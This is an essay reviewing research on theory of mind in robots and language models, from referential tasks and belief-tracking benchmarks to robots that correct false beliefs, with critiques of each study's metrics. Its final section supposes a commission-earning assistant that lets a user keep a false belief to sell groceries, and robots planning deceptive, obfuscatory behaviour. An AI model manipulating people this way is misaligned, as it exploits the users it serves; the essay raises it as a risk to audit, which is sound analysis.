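In "Hidden" and "Distractor", the planner walks over and looks without asking any questions. The Matcher asked once in "Hidden", where nothing it could see fitted the request. In "Distractor", the Matcher usually took a visible object that fitted the request, although the Director couldn't see that object and so couldn't have meant it.

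In both "Near" and "Far", the request fits two objects that both parties can see. The Matcher nearly always took the closer one, which was right in "Near" and wrong in "Far", so its perfect score in "Near" was luck. Annese and colleagues count "Near" among the scenarios that the model solves by ignoring what the Director can't see, but there is nothing to ignore because the Director sees both objects.

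"Not That" is less convincing as a failure. The Matcher sees one object that fits the request and has no sign that there is another. Only the planner, which has the full layout, can determine that a question is needed. A person would probably also take the visible object and apologize if it was the wrong one.

Annese and colleagues tried to improve the Matcher's behavior with worked examples derived from the planner's solutions, but none of the six kinds of example helped consistently. The researchers suspect that the model treats questions as having almost no downside, and that the examples never made the downsides explicit.

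In a companion study, *PerspAct*, Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025) compared a Matcher that writes out its reasoning between actions with one that doesn't. Reasoning reduced wrong first choices in "Distractor" from five out of five trials to three out of five. It made no difference in "Far" or "Not That", where both versions' first choices were wrong every time. These results are much weaker than the significant improvements in accuracy that the abstract describes.

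People also weigh the effort that questions take, and how much they accept depends on what is at stake. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) had 32 people give instructions to robots that either confirmed aloud what they had understood or acted without confirming. The instructions could be indirect. For example, "It's dark in here" may be a request to turn on the lamp in the evening but to open the curtains in the morning.

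Participants found the interaction easiest when the robot understood correctly and acted without comment. When it misunderstood and acted without comment, they had to notice and correct the mistake themselves. In tasks where errors had serious consequences, they valued the spoken confirmation despite the extra effort. A robot that always minimizes talk would therefore suit tasks like fetching a book, but not tasks where a misunderstanding could do damage.

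### Beliefs drawn from a search dialogue

To decide what to say next, an agent has to track what each partner has come to believe during the conversation. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025; presented at SIGDIAL 2026) tested how well language models can do this from a transcript. The study used six recorded dialogues between a searcher, who walks through a building looking for coloured boxes, and a director elsewhere, who has an incomplete map. After each of the 1,142 utterances, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma updated a list of what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do, and what each thought the other believed.

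Two students did the same from the dialogue alone. They then repeated it with video from the searcher's head camera, and the researchers used this second version as the answer key. A language model compared the other lists with the key and sorted the mismatches into four types. A contradiction gives the two people opposing beliefs, an unsupported belief has no basis in the key, an omission leaves out an update, and a wrong fact gets a detail wrong, such as calling a pink box green. For the first dialogue, the researchers also checked by hand which reported mismatches were real.

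| Who made the list | Contradictions | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | Wrong facts | Total | Real mismatches in dialogue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 645 | 394 | 18 | 1,238 | 155 of 177 |
| Gemma | 813 | 446 | 1 | 5 | 1,265 | 147 of 186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 1,510 | 930 | 25 | 3,396 | 383 of 528 |
| Students, without video | 958 | 233 | 383 | 3 | 1,577 | 98 of 187 |

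By the totals, o3-mini and Gemma did better than the students, but each model judged its own lists, while Claude judged the students'. Nearly half of the mismatches Claude reported in the students' list for the first dialogue weren't real. If we count only the real ones, the students made the fewest errors in that dialogue. This ranking is also uncertain, because the check doesn't show how many mismatches each judge missed.

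The unsupported beliefs are more informative. All three models added many more of them than the students did, for instance by giving the searcher a new goal when nothing had changed. The models' errors also clustered where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words. The students had trouble without the video too, so some of the information they needed isn't in the transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz did not test models that could process the video, and newer models may do better.

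Their definition of a contradiction is also a problem. They rank it as the most serious type of error and define it as the searcher and the director holding opposing beliefs about the same thing. If the judges applied this literally, they marked down lists that correctly recorded a disagreement. A director with an incomplete map may well think the green box is in room 2 while the searcher is looking at it in room 3, and an assistant listening in could help only if it had recorded both beliefs.

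## Robots that notice and correct false beliefs

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a kitchen scene to test whether vision-language models can infer that someone has a false belief and use that inference to help them. Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves. David comes in, puts the apple in the refrigerator and leaves too. A robot that keeps accurate belief records would now record that the apple is in the refrigerator and that Alice believes it is still on the table. Alice then comes back and walks around the room.

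The robot can detect that Alice's belief is false by comparing the two records. It then needs other ways to decide whether the false belief affects what she is doing, when to act, and whether to tell her, fetch the apple or stay silent.

| What Alice does | Is her belief about the apple false? | Does it affect what she is doing? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads in the living room | yes | no | stay silent |
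| Washes her hands in the kitchen | yes | no | stay silent |
| Looks over the table, then around the room | yes | probably | tell her or fetch the apple |
| Does the same, but saw David move the apple | no | no | stay silent, since she must want something else |
| Searches after David carried the apple out of the robot's sight | yes | probably | tell her that the apple isn't there any more |

*Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (2019) describes a robot that told its partner important information the partner had missed. *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a framework for deciding what to share and when, based on how relevant the information is and what the person seems to believe.

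Timing involves a trade-off. The longer the robot waits, the surer it can be that Alice wants the apple, but the more time she loses. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants it when she comes in, $w$ the time she would lose before her search makes this obvious, and $c$ the time that a remark costs her. Speaking at once wastes $c$ if she wants something else, and waiting wastes $w$ if she wants the apple. The robot should therefore speak at once only if

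$$p\,w > (1-p)\,c$$

If $p$ is 0.2 and a remark delays Alice by five seconds, the robot should wait unless waiting would delay her by more than 20 seconds. A glance over the table takes less than that, so the robot should wait if that is all she needs to find the apple. It should speak if she had left the apple two floors up and was heading for the stairs.

Telling Alice is quick, and she can ignore the remark if she wanted something else. Fetching the apple commits the robot to its guess about what she wants. If the robot acts without comment, a misunderstanding can continue until its consequences appear, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of spoken confirmation. But fetching has an advantage when the robot's own record is out of date. If David has since eaten the apple, the robot discovers that it is gone and saves Alice the trip to the refrigerator.

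### MindPower and the MindHelper Challenge

MindPower contains 590 scenes from two home simulators. In 390, someone has a false belief, and in the other 200 the model has to work out an unstated goal, such as that of a wheelchair user who can't reach a cup. The model watches the whole video, then writes what happened, what it and the person believe, what it intends to do, and a list of actions. In the apple scene, the reference actions are to walk to the refrigerator, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice.

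The table shows how closely the action lists matched the reference lists, in percent. It also gives GPT-4o's rating, out of 10, of how consistent and helpful each respondent's reasoning was.

| Respondent | Match of the whole sequence | Reference actions included | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.4 | 26.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on MindPower | 11.8 | 15.4 | 8.9 |

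The nine people who took the test surely knew how to help someone find an apple, so their 26% score mainly reflects how strict the scoring is. An answer that simply told Alice to look in the refrigerator would match none of the four reference actions. The Qwen model was trained on examples of the annotators' lists, which must explain part of its lead over GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues note that a model can misinterpret the start of a false-belief scene and still act correctly if it identifies where the object ended up. A program that always fetched the last object someone moved might therefore do well without representing what anyone believes.

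*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes this shortcut less useful by adding situations in which the robot should do nothing. In the MindHelper Challenge, the robot watches events as they unfold and can act at any time. It should stay silent while Alice's false belief is harmless and step in once the belief keeps her from finding the apple.

Their own system, MindClaw, stores the facts and a record of each person's beliefs in a belief table. A *dispatcher* repeatedly chooses whether to update the table, call a module that reasons about the person, call a module that generates actions, or do nothing. When Alice starts searching, the dispatcher should call the reasoning module to judge whether her false belief is hindering her search, and call the action module only if it is. The dispatcher follows rules drawn from earlier successes and failures. When no rule clearly applies, a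 language model makes the choice.

The *precise intervention rate* is the percentage of episodes requiring help in which the robot intervenes within the permitted time. *Task accuracy* is the percentage of episodes in which people watching the recordings judge that the robot's actions completed the task. MindClaw's precise intervention rate is 36.63% in the abstract and 35.71% in the results table, and its task accuracy is 14.36%. Without MindClaw, no model exceeded a precise intervention rate of 12.05% or a task accuracy of 3.80%.

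| System | Precise interventions | Silence when no help was needed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 99.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 86.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| OneThinker | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MindClaw | 35.7 | 99.9 | 14.4 |

OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, never acted, but it still scores 50% on the challenge's combined measure, which averages the first two columns. Any robot that does nothing would get the same score.

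Gemini completed a few tasks without intervening within the permitted time, so help outside that period can evidently work. A robot that warned Alice before she climbed two flights of stairs might get no credit for precise intervention, although she would probably prefer the early warning.

Removing MindClaw's belief table reduced its task accuracy to zero. Removing the rules reduced accuracy to 3.06%, and the dispatcher did nothing in 61% of the cases where it should have recorded a new belief. The comparison with the other models is uneven because MindClaw's rules come from practice on this kind of task, while the other models received only a prompt.

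These figures mean that a deployed MindClaw would fail to step in on time in almost two-thirds of the cases where someone needed help, and would leave about six in seven tasks unfinished. If the task is finding an apple, Alice is no worse off than without a robot, provided she doesn't rely on it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) suggests that a robot could keep patients from taking the wrong medication, but at these rates it would miss most of the mistakes. MindClaw's results also come only from simulators, which can supply a symbolic description of the scene that a real kitchen doesn't.

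The 99.9% rate for silence probably counts individual moments at which the robot could have acted, although Zhang and colleagues define it as a percentage of episodes. A rate of 99.90% would require about a thousand episodes, but MindPower has only 590 scenes, and the intervention rates are consistent with about 85 episodes per model. If the silence rate does count moments, a robot that checked every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would interrupt people needlessly about six times a day.

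### Toys that change places

Hellou and colleagues adapted an experiment with 18-month-old infants for Pepper, the humanoid robot that Dissing and Bolander also used. A "searcher" puts a toy in one of two boxes, and a "tricker" moves it to the other. The searcher then returns to the original box.

If the searcher was out of the room during the move, Pepper should point to the other box. If the searcher watched the move, they know the toy isn't in the box they have gone to, so Pepper should conclude that they don't want the toy. The searcher does the same thing in both cases, so Pepper can decide whether to help only by working out what they believe. Alice's search of the kitchen table is ambiguous in the same way if she might have seen David move the apple.

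The robot uses the Bayesian model of Baker and colleagues to infer the searcher's belief and preference together. Hellou and colleagues first tested the model on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes. When the searcher had a false belief in half of the cases, the model inferred one about half of the time, though the matching rates don't show that it was right in each case. It was less accurate about preferences when it judged them while the searcher was away from the boxes. When the searcher wanted the toy in half of the cases, the model inferred that preference less than 40% of the time.

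Pepper then responded correctly to two actors in both versions of the scene, so the model can run on a robot. The test didn't measure how well the robot would help people who aren't following a script.

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) extended the model and tested how people respond to such a robot. In an online simulation, participants saw a ball and a teddy bear in a room. Fog then hid the toys while the researchers swapped them. The robot asked each participant whether to tidy up the left or the right toy first. The researchers analysed data from 110 participants, each of whom met one of four versions of the robot.

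| What the robot took into account | What it did at the first toy |
|---|---|
| Belief and preference | Said that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to pick this one up or go to the other |
| Belief only | Said that someone seemed to have switched the toys, and picked this one up |
| Preference only | Said it was picking up the object the participant had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the side the participant had not chosen, and said it was picking up the object |

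Participants rated both robots that mentioned the swap as more transparent than the other two, meaning easier to understand and predict and closer to what they expected. They also rated these two as more helpful for understanding what had changed. The robot that considered both belief and preference did not differ significantly from the belief-only robot in transparency or in how much theory of mind participants thought it had. The only significant difference in trust was between the belief-only robot and the robot that considered neither belief nor preference, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted that the most transparent robot would also be the most trusted.

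Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a robot which considers desires and beliefs reduces misunderstandings. But they collected ratings and did not ask participants where they thought the toys were after the robot had spoken. The robot's explanations were also scripted, so a robot with no model of the user could have told participants in the same words that the toys had changed places. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people like to hear about such changes, but it does little to show that the robot needs to infer their beliefs first.

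The model can also use a person's reply to judge whether a correction worked. In one example, the user asks for the ball, but the robot finds the teddy bear where the user expected the ball and says that the toys have moved. If the user then sends the robot to the other location, the model infers that they now know where the ball is. If the user tells it to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that they still have a false belief. This last inference could be wrong, because the robot has to tidy up both toys anyway and the user may no longer care which comes first.

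Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buehler and colleagues in which participants made sushi with a robot that pointed them to the right ingredient when they had a false belief. These participants recovered from gaps in their knowledge much earlier than people who received no information. A hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the result shows that timely corrections help, but not that a robot can work out when to give them.

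### When the false belief is about the robot

Alice can also be wrong about the robot. If she asks it for the apple and it does nothing, she may not realize that it hasn't detected one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses such misunderstandings for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm built for people with severe motor impairments. *Model reconciliation* means finding where the robot's model of a situation differs from the person's and explaining the difference.

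When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's lists of known objects, detected objects and possible actions. It looks for four kinds of difference:

| | About an object | About an action |
|---|---|---|
| In general | The robot has no entry for pineapples | Nobody has trained the robot to cut apples |
| In this scene | The robot hasn't detected the purple mug | The robot can't pour because it believes it isn't holding the thermos |

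If the robot can in fact do what the user asked about, it says so. The robot can tell which belief matters from the question, so it doesn't need a full record of the user's beliefs.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each, and one of the researchers and a language model judged the answers. The system gave correct explanations in 100% of cases when an object was missing from the robot's model of the scene, and in 79% when a condition for the action was unmet. Some errors arose because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the 79% to 92%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

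The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system overwrites its own entry. If the user insists that an undetected object is there, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object anyway and asks the user to steer the gripper to it.

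This deference makes sense when the user is looking at the microwave. It would be a mistake with Alice, who last saw the apple before David moved it. If she insisted that it was on the table and the robot deferred to her, they would both be wrong. The robots that correct false beliefs instead assume that their own record is right. A household robot needs some way to decide whose belief to trust, such as storing when it and the user each last saw the object and trusting the more recent observation.

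In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a program that has introduced more than 11,000 online students to classmates with similar interests. Users frequently asked for changes to its records about them, either because it had misunderstood them or because their circumstances had changed. In one example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their current location.

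### Reading minds or reading the prompt

A robot's correct response doesn't prove that it has worked out what someone believes. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether GPT-4 could judge how a robot's behaviour would look to a person watching it. For instance, if a robot that can take a block to the left or the right picks it up and steps left, GPT-4 has to judge whether an observer could tell where the robot is going. In 20 such situations, GPT-4's answers resembled those of 100 human participants, who also generally agreed with its explanations.

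Verma and colleagues then added a sentence stating that the observer can't see the robot. They now counted "can't say" as the correct answer, and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. In another test, they put a label on the robot that read "Not a Legible Agent", but the observer couldn't read the label. It should have made no difference, but GPT-4's accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that language models lack theory of mind and that the models' good first answers create an illusion of it.

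The failure is serious for a robot that relies on such a model, but the answer key is debatable. The prompt defines behaviour as legible if the observer can identify the robot's goal. An observer who can't see the robot can't do that, so "no" is also a reasonable answer. Five of the 20 people who watched a blurred video of a real robot chose "no". GPT-4's image version failed more clearly, because it reported that it couldn't see the robot acting and still got the question about the observer wrong.

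Newer models do better on some tests of this kind, but their answers can still change greatly with wording, as Guo and colleagues found with the Director Task.

Researchers have rarely checked whether a robot's explanations reflect how it reached its decision. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies, including Verma's and Angelopoulos's, and found none that had checked this. Some of their other criteria are crude. For example, they count a study as having tested whether explanations are consistent if it had at least 100 participants, but sample size doesn't show whether a study tested consistency.

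Removing MindClaw's belief table is a more direct check, because it shows that the system's help depends on the stored beliefs. A stricter test would change Alice's entry from "table" to "refrigerator" and nothing else. If the robot still brought her the apple, her recorded belief could not be the reason.

### Stale records, constant watching and useful silence

A robot with an outdated map can replace one false belief with another. If David has taken the apple to work and the robot tells Alice that it is in the refrigerator, she may trust this new false belief more than her old one because it came from a machine that watches the kitchen. The robot could reduce this risk by saying what it saw and when, for example that David put the apple in the refrigerator at nine. Alice can then judge whether it is likely to still be there.

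The robot has to watch people almost constantly to keep its map current. The MindHelper Challenge requires continuous observation of a home, and some of its scenes include children and wheelchair users. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss privacy. A belief table also records who was in which room and what they saw there, so it could reveal a lot about a family even if the robot deleted all its video. Correcting one person's belief may also reveal another person's secret. If David has hidden Alice's birthday present, the robot should not correct her false belief about the cupboard.

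The same record would also help a robot take advantage of Alice. Verma and colleagues include "obfuscatory" behaviour, which keeps several possible goals open in order to deceive an observer, among the types that robots may need to plan. Exploiting a false belief can be simpler. An assistant that earned a commission on groceries could let Alice believe that she had run out of apples and offer to order more. In an experiment described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, people watched a robot take the Sally-Anne test and then played an investment game with it. On average, they invested more money in a robot that showed a higher level of theory of mind. The ability that lets a robot correct false beliefs may therefore also make people easier to exploit.

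Alice can't tell this silence from considerate silence by watching the robot. An inspector with access to the belief table could look for cases where the robot recorded that a false belief was causing her trouble and still said nothing. But the inspector would need a long record of what everyone in the house did and believed, and the family might want the robot to delete that record.
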